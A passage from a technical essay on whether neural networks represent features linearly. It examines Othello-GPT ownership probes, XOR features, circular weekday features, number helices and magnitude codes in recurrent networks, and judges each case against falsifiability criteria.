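$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0,$$

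and adding these gives γ > 0. The two white cases require

$$\alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0,$$

and adding these gives γ < 0. No probe can satisfy all four conditions. Logicians call this relationship an exclusive-or (XOR), because a disc is white when exactly one of *m* and *t* is −1.

The measured accuracy fits this explanation. About 47% of squares are empty in an average position. If the linear probe classified all of these correctly, its overall accuracy of 75% means that it got the colour right for only about 53% of the discs, which is little better than chance. The explanation also implies that a linear probe for colour should work if it is trained and tested only on black's turns, since *t* is then constant. Nanda found that such a probe was nearly perfectly accurate on black's turns, and that it worked reasonably well on white's turns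 with its predictions reversed.

A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself. Two hidden units are enough, because

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t) - 1$$

in all four cases. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a general version of this objection in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. The first paper did not impress her, because a powerful enough probe could work out the board even from activations that merely stored the list of moves. The linear result changed her mind, and she and several collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

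The interventions by Li and colleagues could not show whether the model stored a disc's colour or its owner. Within a single position the turn is fixed, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. A fixed steering vector does distinguish the two, because a "mine" vector has to make a disc black on black's turns and white on white's turns. The "mine" vectors worked, which is evidence that the model stores ownership.

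### Discovery or evasion?

According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from an underlying linear code. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the first paper and later the second, had thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Anthropic's interpretability team called the exchange "perhaps the strongest evidence yet from a Popperian perspective", because the hypothesis had implied something that contradicted the available evidence and turned out to be true.

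This praise is only partly deserved. Olah predicted that some linear code existed, and a failed search could not have refuted that, because a defender could always have told Nanda to keep looking. The riskier predictions came after Nanda named the variable. Probes for ownership had to work on new games, and the same vectors had to steer the model on both players' turns.

Redefining the variable after a probe fails raises a worry about evasion, since anyone can define a feature as whatever a given direction measures, and so some variable always fits. Requiring a variable that people can describe helps, but may not be enough. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can read almost any smooth target from a layer with enough nonlinear functions of the input, even random ones. A high probe score may then show only that the layer contains many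 such functions.

Othello-GPT's layers were not rich enough for linear probes to read colour from them. Ownership is about as hard to guess as colour without tracking the flips that change a disc's colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that uses which player placed each disc but ignores all later flips. The baseline scored 0.80 for colour and 0.81 for ownership. The linear probe for colour scored 0.74, below its baseline, while the one for ownership scored 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score (calculated from unrounded figures).

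If linear readouts of the board were easy to find, we would also expect the model to contain several. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this with a probe that was 99.4% accurate. It removed the probe's two directions for each square from the activations, then trained a new probe, which scored 33%, no better than guessing among three options.

The new variable led to further findings. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that attend only to the mover's own earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also found directions for "this disc has just been flipped". Subtracting the corresponding direction for a flipped disc reduced the model's errors on the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from ownership and looks for structure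 shared by the probes for different squares.

Ownership does not explain everything the model does. In the second half of the game, the model often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the probes could read the whole board, so it may also use shortcuts. Steering with the ownership vectors still worked there, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. Mitchell describes a later project that found many neurons with narrow rules for small parts of the board, which together compute who owns each disc. Ownership computed this way can still be represented linearly.

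The finding that Othello models represent the board has been replicated more broadly than the finding that they encode ownership linearly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. Their main test matched the models' representations to the board without training a probe on labelled positions, and reached up to 99% accuracy. This supports the claim that such models represent the board, but it does not directly test whether each model encodes ownership linearly.

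Nanda and colleagues were themselves cautious about what counts as a natural variable. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may be "in the eye of the beholder". But an experiment could help decide between the two descriptions. Gravity depends on squared distance, so if later layers use the neuron only to compute gravity, raising its value from 1 to 4 should have the same effect as moving the objects from distance 1 to distance 2. Adding another 3 should have the same effect as moving them only to about 2.65, the square root of 7. If later layers also computed the distance from the neuron and used it elsewhere, the network would use both variables, and the neuron would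 encode only one of them linearly.

### When exclusive-ors are linear too

Large language models make it harder to tell the right variable from the wrong one. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that when such a model linearly represents two features, it often linearly represents their exclusive-or (XOR) too, even without an obvious use for it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found this so implausible that he ran experiments to disprove it, but the results supported Shah's claim.

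Marks used statements about the locations of cities, some of them negated, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. His test variable was the exclusive-or of two conditions: it was true if the statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. A model has no obvious need for this variable, but linear probes read it almost perfectly from a middle layer of Llama-2-13B. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probes' accuracy was no better than 75%. A probe can reach 75% by computing whether at least one condition holds, which matches the exclusive-or in three of the four cases.

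If a layer has directions for two features *a* and *b*, with values of 1 or −1, and also for their product *ab*, a linear probe can read every possible combination of them. For example, "both are true" is

$$\frac{a + b + ab - 1}{2},$$

which is 1 if both are 1 and −1 otherwise. A successful probe then tells us very little about which combination the model treats as a variable. If Othello-GPT had worked like this, it would have had a direction for *mt*, which is colour. The first linear probes would have succeeded, and nobody would have had a reason to look for ownership.

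Marks was puzzled that probes ever work on new kinds of input. His probe for truth, trained on statements that began with "Alice", worked well on statements that began with "Bob". To see why this is surprising, suppose we train a probe for *a* on texts where *b* is always −1. On these texts, *a* and −*ab* are identical, so the probe may rely on both equally. On texts where *b* is 1, the two have opposite signs and cancel out, so the probe should do no better than chance.

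One answer is that the exclusive-or is weaker in the activations. Suppose the directions for *a* and *ab* are orthogonal, and the signal for *ab* is *s* times as strong as that for *a*. Training tends to produce a probe that weights the two signals in proportion to their strength. Its reading is then *a*(1 + *s*²) on the training texts and *a*(1 − *s*²) on the new ones. With *s* = 1 the new reading is zero, but with *s* = 0.5 it is still 0.75*a*, which has the correct sign. Marks's plots do show the exclusive-or varying less than the two original features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a similar result in a toy model, where a probe needed weights of up to 13.3 to read an exclusive-or but only 4 to read an original feature. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe would tend to rely on the original feature.

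A weak signal of this kind could be a by-product. One commenter replying to Marks suggested that a model computes *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, perhaps because the same attention heads (the parts that copy information between words) serve both. If the difference is systematic, a probe can use it to read the exclusive-or, even though the model never computed the exclusive-or for a purpose. Other commenters questioned how general the effect is. Someone who tried a similar experiment on another model got over 90% accuracy for each original feature but at most 75% for the exclusive-or. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, another group got above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

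Marks tested whether probes could read these variables but didn't test whether the model used them, so his results don't establish that the exclusive-ors are features in the strong version's sense. They do show that an accurate linear probe isn't enough to justify a redefinition in a large language model. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, each with its own exclusive-or, so a defender could find an accurate probe for many variables that the model may never use.

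### Is Monday the feature?

In 2026, Vompa redefined the encoded variable for language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. On this view, the days together may form a curved shape, but each day, such as Monday, is its own feature and is linearly separable from the others.

The days are linearly separable, but this follows from their arrangement on a circle. If the circle has radius 1, projecting the days onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. A threshold can pick out any point in a finite set on a circle, although the margin shrinks as the points get closer. For the 1,440 minutes of a day, the values for the chosen minute and its neighbours would differ by only about 0.00001.

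If each day has its own feature, the weighted-sum formula fits any seven points, even random ones. Seven separate labels also leave out the order of the days, which a model needs to find the day two days after Monday. Interventions that move the activation along the circle change the model's answers predictably, so the order appears to matter to the computation.

If Li and colleagues had accepted this kind of redefinition, they would have had no puzzle to solve. The sum *m* + *t* is greater than 1 only for a black disc on black's turn, so a linear probe can identify that combination, and similar probes can identify the other three. Someone could have called all four combinations features and concluded that colour was no counterexample. Nobody would then have discovered the more informative variable, ownership.

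Vompa also offers a more promising idea, that networks represent basic features linearly and derive more complex properties from them nonlinearly. On this view, an apparently nonlinear representation is an unsolved problem rather than a refutation. Olah viewed Othello similarly, and this led to a testable claim because Nanda identified the basic variable. To make a similar claim testable for weekdays, someone would have to name basic features that explain the circle and predict something new about it.

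### Four criteria for a legitimate redefinition

Researchers have to specify the new variable before testing it. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linearity name the model, the layer, the feature, the set of inputs and the permitted error. With a permitted error of 5%, the claim that Othello-GPT represents disc colour linearly remains false. The claim about ownership is a new hypothesis, which has to pass its own test. Researchers may get the idea from any source, including the network's neurons, as long as they test it on new data.

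The new variable should also simplify the description of the network. Its definition must not mention the activations, which excludes "whatever this direction measures". It should not be easier to guess from the input than the old variable, because then a better probe score might reflect only an easier target. Garg uses baselines to make this comparison for Othello.

An intervention must show that the model uses the new variable, and it should distinguish that variable from the old one. Intervening with a fixed "mine" vector does this, but changing the colour within a single position does not.

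Finally, the variable should predict results in situations other than those that suggested it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but failed on negated statements, apparently because they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Garg reports a more successful case. Published truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49 on the same test. Lakatos also required a progressive change to make new predictions of this kind.

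| Criterion | Disc ownership instead of colour | Exclusive-ors in language models | Each weekday instead of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified before the test | Mostly: the idea came from a neuron, but the tests used new games | Yes: Shah's suggestion came before Marks's experiments | No: the proposal followed the discovery of the circle |
| Simpler | Yes: one variable replaces a product of two | No: each pair of features adds another variable | No: seven labels replace one position and lose the order |
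| Causally used | Yes: fixed vectors change the predicted moves | Unknown: the evidence comes only from probes | Unclear: moving along the circle works, but the circle already predicts that |
| Predictive elsewhere | Yes within Othello, including flipped discs | Mixed: strong in Llama-2-13B, weak or absent in other models | No new prediction so far |

Only the Othello redefinition comes close to meeting all four criteria. The legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move, and there is no evidence that the model uses colour separately, so colour is no longer a counterexample to the strong version. It would be one again if someone found a part of the model that did use colour, for instance one that behaved differently for black and white when ownership was the same.

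## If a feature may span many dimensions, does the hypothesis still exclude anything?

The remaining defence of the hypothesis is to let a feature occupy several dimensions, as with the days of the week, which are represented as points on a circle. But if defenders can add as many dimensions as they like, no result can falsify the hypothesis, because the whole activation space is always large enough to contain the feature.

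### Features that do not split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the circle the standard example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a *k*-dimensional feature as a function that assigns *k* numbers to every input on which it is active. Under this definition alone, anyone could combine two unrelated one-dimensional features and call the pair a two-dimensional feature. They therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together.

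Independent parts satisfy

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place. If the parts are never active together, the distribution is a mixture,

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b),$$

in which a share *w* of the inputs has *b* = 0 and the rest lie elsewhere. A feature for dog breeds that gives each breed its own axis would be a mixture. If no rotation and shift can split a feature in either way, it is irreducible.

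Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. However we rotate the axes, knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, so the two are not independent. No straight line meets the circle in more than two points, so the distribution is not a mixture either. Seven exact points would count as reducible under the literal definition, because a line through any two of them holds two sevenths of the distribution. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility with two scores. One is the least we can learn about one part from the other under any rotation, and the other is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band. They admit that the result may be subjective.

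Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for such features. An SAE could cover a circle's plane with two directions, but it would then have to activate both for almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It tends to learn many similar directions spread around the circle instead. They therefore grouped similar directions into clusters and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2 they made 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 by eye. Three of them showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on the two scores combined. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other clear case. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

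### What the models do with the circles

Engels and colleagues then gave models 49 problems about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of the weekday problems and 143 of the month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too, so having the circles does not show that a model can calculate with them.

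For the two larger models, they edited the activation at the word for the day or month. They fitted a plane in which the days form a circle, moved the point for one day to the position of another, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. This left the position on the circle as the only information about the day at that word and layer. In early layers, this edit changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

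The plane found by clustering SAE directions also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, interventions on this plane favoured the new answer over the old one by 2.01 in log-odds, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the prompts. When both planes were applied two layers earlier, the SAE's plane gave 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. If the SAE's circle were an artefact, its plane should not have been more robust than one fitted only to these prompts.

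These results show that the circle represents the day, but not that the model adds days by rotating the circle. A closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, does not add this way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it combines the two inputs at layer 18 on the last token, but they could not reliably find the circle for the answer on that token until layers 22 to 25. The model instead works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction, from months to sums, produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too large by exactly 100) and never produced a month.

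The claim that a model rotates the weekday circle to add days is therefore refutable, and for this model it is false. A multidimensional feature can support risky predictions if someone specifies its shape and what the network does with it.

### What the new title concedes

The paper on circles was originally called "Not all language model features are linear", the title Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) still cite in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Engels and colleagues changed "linear" to "one-dimensionally linear" after other researchers objected that a feature can have several dimensions without being nonlinear. They explain in a footnote that the circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace is not a line.

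Allowing features to span many dimensions weakens the hypothesis considerably. Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that all representations lie along lines and that activations are sparse sums of those representations, and they dispute only the first. The circular features are therefore a counterexample to the strong version if "direction" means a single line, but they are not evidence that features don't add together.

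Chris Olah drew the same distinction in Anthropic's July 2024 updates. He wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considered linearity the deeper claim and the one that generally matters. He also noted that the 2022 paper had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, which the team never published. So the team did not invent the extension to deal with the circles, although nobody could test it while it was unwritten.

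Olah's mathematical linearity has two conditions. Composition as addition means that when several features are present, their vectors add up. Intensity as scaling means that when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer without changing direction. For a weekday circle, each day then has its own ray from the origin. "Tuesday" lies on the same ray whether it is faint or prominent, and as the intensity falls to zero the whole circle shrinks to a point. Changing the day means changing the angle. (A constant offset may move the point that counts as the origin.)

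A formula from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, expresses both conditions. For an input *x*, the activation is

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x),$$

where $\rho_f(x) \geq 0$ is the intensity of feature *f* and $v_f(x)$ is a vector of length 1 in that feature's subspace $V_f$. If $v_f(x)$ is the same for every input, this is the one-dimensional formula again.

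Probing and steering still work if features can be multidimensional, because each ray has a fixed meaning and someone who only wants to detect "Tuesday" can still use one direction. Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt easily to such features. But if representations were not mathematically linear, he wrote, it would be "back to the drawing board", and questions such as how to interpret a network's weights would be open again. This is the kind of commitment Popper asked for, because Olah said in advance which failure would matter. However, Olah was not at all confident that his definitions would last, and he considered adding a third condition, that a linear function can approximately recover a feature's intensity.

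### How extra dimensions make the claim empty

Without further restrictions, the formula is true of every network. A single feature can have the whole activation space as its subspace, the length of the activation as its intensity, and the activation divided by its length as $v_f(x)$. With only one feature, there is nothing else to add, and scaling holds by definition. Engels and colleagues noticed a similar problem with an alternative definition they considered, based on finding a subspace whose contents determine the model's answer. The whole space always qualifies, so they added the condition that no smaller subspace does.

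The claim can be nearly empty even when the subspace is much smaller than the whole space. Suppose we average a model's activations for each day of the week, which gives seven points. Unless they happen to be specially arranged, these points are affinely independent, meaning that they span six dimensions, just as three points that don't lie on one line span a plane. A linear readout in six dimensions has six weights and a constant, which is one adjustable number for each day. We can therefore choose these numbers to give each day any value we like, such as its position in the week, its position in the alphabet or a random number.

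Any seven points lie in some six-dimensional subspace, including points from a network with random weights, so we learn almost nothing about a model from the claim that its days of the week do. The claim that the days lie in order around a circle in a plane excludes much more. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide the days into two groups, and in six dimensions a linear readout with a threshold can produce all of them. On the circle, it can produce only the 44 that separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest (including the two with all seven days in one group). It can separate the weekend from the rest of the week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. If a linear readout in that plane did separate those three, the circle claim would be wrong.

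*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats a line and a *k*-dimensional subspace as different mathematical objects, although a claim about either can be linear. Evidence for a subspace is therefore not automatically evidence for a direction.

### A limit on dimensions

The simplest way to make the hypothesis exclude something again is to limit the number of dimensions before the test. The limit has to be small compared with the number of values the variable can take, not just compared with the size of the layer. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the numbers from 0 to 99 with a helix, a spiral that combines a straight line with several circles. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text as a twisting curve.

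| Variable | Number of values | Dimensions that can fit any arrangement | Dimensions in the reported structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Month | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Number from 0 to 99 | 100 | 99 | 9 |
| Characters in the line | 150 | 149 | 6 |

All four structures are much smaller than the trivial ones, but the researchers did not fix the number of dimensions in advance. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, chose six because that many captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages.

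*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports a test of two competing predictions on artificial data governed by five independent factors, each with a three-dimensional latent space. A network that represented every combination jointly would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. One that represented the factors separately and added them would need about 10, two for each factor. After training, 11 dimensions were enough to explain 95% of the variance, even in networks with layers of up to 480 dimensions, which had room for the joint code. The number of dimensions therefore distinguished two theories that would both fit the vague claim that features occupy "some subspace".

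Limiting a feature to too few dimensions can make a useful claim false. Modell and colleagues found that the circles for days and months in Mistral 7B also bend through a third dimension, which the earlier two-dimensional plots did not show. A network may benefit from such bends. If it stores a quantity *z* along a line, the next layer can read only *z* (rescaled or shifted) with a weighted sum, but if the network stores *z* along a curve with coordinates *z* and *z*², the next layer can read both. Each extra dimension lets the next layer read another function of *z*, and with enough dimensions it can read every function of *z*.

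One can therefore describe a multidimensional feature by its number of dimensions and by the functions linearly readable from it. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that learns these functions from data. Applied to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, the probe showed that a middle layer of Llama 2-7b separates the decades approximately linearly. Moving the activation along the resulting curve also influenced the release year the model gave. A claim that specifies these functions can fail on new titles, and it excludes every function the probe cannot read.

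A broader definition of "linear" can undo these gains. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how a language model represents beliefs about the mean of a bell curve. Linear probes trained at one place on the curved representation worked only nearby, which the paper interprets as a limit on any single global direction. It still calls the representation "linearly represented" because a family of local probes covers it. Any smooth curve would pass that test with enough probes, so this definition excludes very little unless it also limits the number of probes.

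### What irreducibility and additivity exclude

Irreducibility distinguishes kinds of features, but it does not exclude any representation. It also depends as much on the data as on the network. For example, if all the places in a dataset lie along a diagonal coastline, latitude and longitude are not independent, and the two directions that represent them may form one irreducible feature.

A circle doesn't prove that a network has a multidimensional feature. In an experiment in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a small network compressed lists of which words occur in passages of text. By construction, each month was a one-dimensional feature with its own direction, but the twelve directions still formed a circle because months close together in the year tend to occur in the same passages.

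Olah suggested looking for continuity to tell the two cases apart. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a continuous feature is a more natural description than seven separate ones. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B. The phrase "very early on" shifted a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it towards the next. This counts against treating each weekday as its own feature, though a defender of that view could still describe the intermediate points as mixtures of two days.

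The claim that features combine by addition excludes much more. Suppose a model represents the day of the week and the language of a text, English or French, as separate features. Additivity requires the vector from English to French to be the same for all seven days, whatever shape the days form and however many dimensions they occupy. If the vector for Monday differs from the one for Thursday by more than an agreed margin of error, the claim is false.

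A defender can avoid refutation by merging day and language into one feature, "day in a language", with fourteen values. The merged feature may still count as irreducible, because it generally won't split into independent parts if the shift from English to French varies from day to day. The failure of additivity would then look like the discovery of a larger feature. To prevent this, researchers who make a multidimensional claim should fix the number of dimensions and the other features with which the feature must combine beforehand, along with the items Lee and colleagues already list.

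### Does distance from the origin mean intensity?

Scaling can also exclude results, but only if we define "intensity" independently of the vector's length. We can judge the intensity of sentiment or size from the text, but it is less clear what intensity means for a weekday. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that length may mean something different for categories such as languages and animals. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that, for properties without degrees, length reflects how much evidence the input provides for the property or how salient the input makes it. On that reading, the vector for "Tuesday" should be shorter when the text only hints at the day, and its angle should stay the same.

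The weekday circle passes part of this test. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to many positions in the plane, at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and found that the angle encodes the day. In GPT-2 they also found a separate direction that behaves like intensity and sets the radius of the circle, which makes the structure a cone. But in these experiments they did not compare the radius with an independent measure of how strongly a text indicates a day.

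Numbers are a harder case. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted represents a number *a* by nine functions,

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

each multiplied by its own fixed vector. The circle with *T* = 10, for example, encodes the last digit. In the language model GPT-J, they took a sum such as *a* + *b*, replaced *a* with another number, and then restored the activation for *a* in several ways. Restoring the complete activation raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. The helix alone achieved 7.21, the circles without the straight line 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, so nine functions are not enough to fit just anything.

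Kantamneni and Tegmark count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. But the helix formula is also a weighted sum of nine fixed directions, which matches the description in *Toy Models of Superposition* if we accept cos(2π*a*/10) as a feature. The dispute is about whether the cosine is itself a feature or only one coordinate of a "last digit" feature. Irreducibility favours the second description, since the cosine and sine are never independent.

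The straight part of the helix is hard to reconcile with the idea that scaling a vector changes only a feature's intensity. Suppose the origin is at *a* = 0, and we double the vector for 20. The angles on the circles still indicate 20, but the linear coordinate now indicates 40, because distance from the origin along it represents the number itself. This conflict may matter little for addition, which relies mostly on the circles, and its size depends on where the origin is. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test what happens when the whole vector is rescaled. Feucht and colleagues did something close to this for the circular part in Llama-3.1-8B. They set the angles to those of a chosen sum and made the circles ten times larger, and the answers tended to follow the angles. This supports reading the circles' size as strength, but the experiment did not test the straight part.

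The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why a network might not represent a quantity as distance along a single direction. The model has to track the count to break lines in the right place in fixed-width text. It represents the count along a curve, even though a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues point out two disadvantages of using a single direction instead. To keep neighbouring counts far enough apart, the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. Comparing the count with the line width would also be difficult, because the product of two single numbers keeps growing and has no peak where they match. With curves, the model can rotate one to line up with the other, so that their dot product is largest when the count is just below the width.

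They found an attention head that does this, and intervening in the six-dimensional subspace changed where the model broke lines. They also predicted from the geometry that further heads would be needed to produce a curved output, and they found those heads, each with a different offset. This is the best evidence that allowing several dimensions can be progressive in Lakatos's sense, because the shape of the curve led them to discover something about the mechanism that they would not have predicted from the probe's high score.

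Their reading of distance is less secure. They treat the angle as the count and the length as the model's confidence in it, but they say they did not study how the model handles uncertainty. Their experiments suggest a way to test this reading. Inserting the characters "@@", which mark a position in some computer code, disrupts the heads that count characters and, with them, the line break. If length means confidence, and the insertion makes the model less certain of the count, the vector should become shorter. If the vector instead keeps its length and turns towards a different count, the insertion has changed the estimate. If shortening the vector changed which count it represents, that would violate intensity as scaling.

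## Which observed representations resist a linear description?

In some small recurrent networks, a vector's direction determines which item it represents, and its length determines the item's position in a sequence rather than how strongly the item is present. Csordás, Manning and colleagues discovered this code and presented it as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). The code is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than circles and helices are, because letting a feature span several dimensions does not help.

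### Storing a sequence by magnitude

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single activation vector after each token. Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat it. During the repetition, the network's only input at each step was the token it had just produced, so the activation vector had to hold the whole sequence. Networks with 48-dimensional vectors repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, those with 64 dimensions repeated 97%, and larger ones repeated practically all.

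Csordás and colleagues first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. They trained a method to find these subspaces and tested them with interchange interventions. For example, they replaced the contents of the third position's subspace with those from another sequence, then checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with only the third token changed. This worked every time with 1,024 dimensions and never with 64.

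The next hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens, each pair in its own subspace. A network that receives its own output as input could use these pairs to look up the token it had just produced and find the next one. Interventions based on this hypothesis worked in medium-sized networks but still failed in the smallest.

The networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the activation, suggested a third hypothesis. In the largest network, the gates closed abruptly at different times, which reserved separate dimensions for each position. In the network with 64 dimensions, they all closed gradually and together. This suggested that the small network adds a token's vector in the same direction at every position, but makes it smaller at each later one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the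 largest layer before it can read the next.

To test the idea, they learned a vector $E$ for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each position. They replaced token *a* with token *b* at position *j* by adding

$$s_j\,(E_b - E_a)$$

to the activation. In 64-dimensional networks this produced the intended sequence 87% of the time. When they removed the exponential decay from the scale and fixed its linear trend, it worked only 21% of the time.

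| Dimensions | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The magnitude-based intervention also works in the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position. Its success alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses a magnitude code. The evidence that the small networks use one is that the magnitude-based intervention works in them while both linear interventions fail.

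Probes gave the same result. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence from the activation of a 64-dimensional network 1% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer did so only 4% of the time. A probe that identified one token, subtracted its vector and then identified the next succeeded 97% of the time. In Othello, by contrast, an ordinary nonlinear probe could read the board even with the wrong labels.

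### Which versions does a magnitude code refute?

The smallest possible magnitude code is enough to work this out. Suppose a network stores two tokens, $t_1$ and $t_2$, each equal to 1 or −1, in a single number:

$$h = t_1 + 0.1\,t_2.$$

| *h* | $t_1$ | $t_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold at 0 recovers $t_1$, but no threshold recovers $t_2$, because its value alternates as *h* increases. A graded linear readout can't recover $t_2$ either. Its readings at −1.1 and 0.9 should both be negative. Since −0.9 = 0.9 × (−1.1) + 0.1 × 0.9, the reading at −0.9 is a weighted average of those two, so it would also be negative, although $t_2$ is 1 there. Every linear probe is therefore off by at least 1 on some input, so its worst-case error is no better than that of always answering 0.

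Peeling recovers both tokens. The sign of *h* gives $t_1$, and subtracting $t_1$ leaves $0.1\,t_2$, whose sign gives $t_2$. The network must take the sign of *h*, a nonlinear step, before it can recover $t_2$.

The magnitude code thus refutes the claim that every feature a network uses is linearly accessible, but not the claim of linear representation. If we count each combination of token and position as a feature, such as "*b* in position 2", the activation is the sum of one fixed vector for each feature present, as the formula in *Toy Models of Superposition* requires. Csordás and colleagues rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of this kind. Garg and colleagues leave open when features can be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. A magnitude code shows the reverse, that features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

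Steering also works, but only with a vector of the right length. Adding 0.2 to *h* changes $t_2$ from −1 to 1 whatever $t_1$ is. Adding 2 changes $t_1$ from −1 to 1 without changing $t_2$. Both vectors point in the same direction, so their length determines which token changes. The representation therefore meets Olah's condition that features combine by addition, but not his condition that a longer vector means more of the same feature.

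Whether this case counts as linear depends on which published definition is used. Lee and colleagues count it as a counterexample to the strong version, which they define as the claim that all features a network uses "are represented by linear directions". Barez and colleagues require that adding a linear feature's direction should influence behaviour, and that projecting the activation onto that direction should roughly measure the feature's strength. The second token meets the steering requirement, at least for a push of the right size, but not the measurement requirement. However, their formula for the strong version requires only that activations be approximately weighted sums of feature directions, which is true of the magnitude code.

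The result is also mixed under Park and colleagues' framework. The code has the subspace property, because differences between tokens are parallel at every position, but it lacks the measurement property. Their theorem that the subspace property implies the measurement property does not apply, because the network outputs the second token only after a further nonlinear update.

The measurement requirement should settle whether this representation is linear, because a direction that several features share does not identify any of them. An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn one direction for each token and ignore the token's position. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the activation for the sequence *b*, *b*, *c* contains the vector for *b* at strength 1.1, and the activation for *b*, *c*, *b* contains it at strength 1.01. A researcher would probably dismiss this as a small difference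 in intensity, although it encodes the order of the tokens.

The strong version still fails here if each feature can have several dimensions. All the positions use the same dimensions, so no subspace contains the second token without the first. One could treat the entire sequence as a single feature, but with nine tokens that feature would have 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, possible values.

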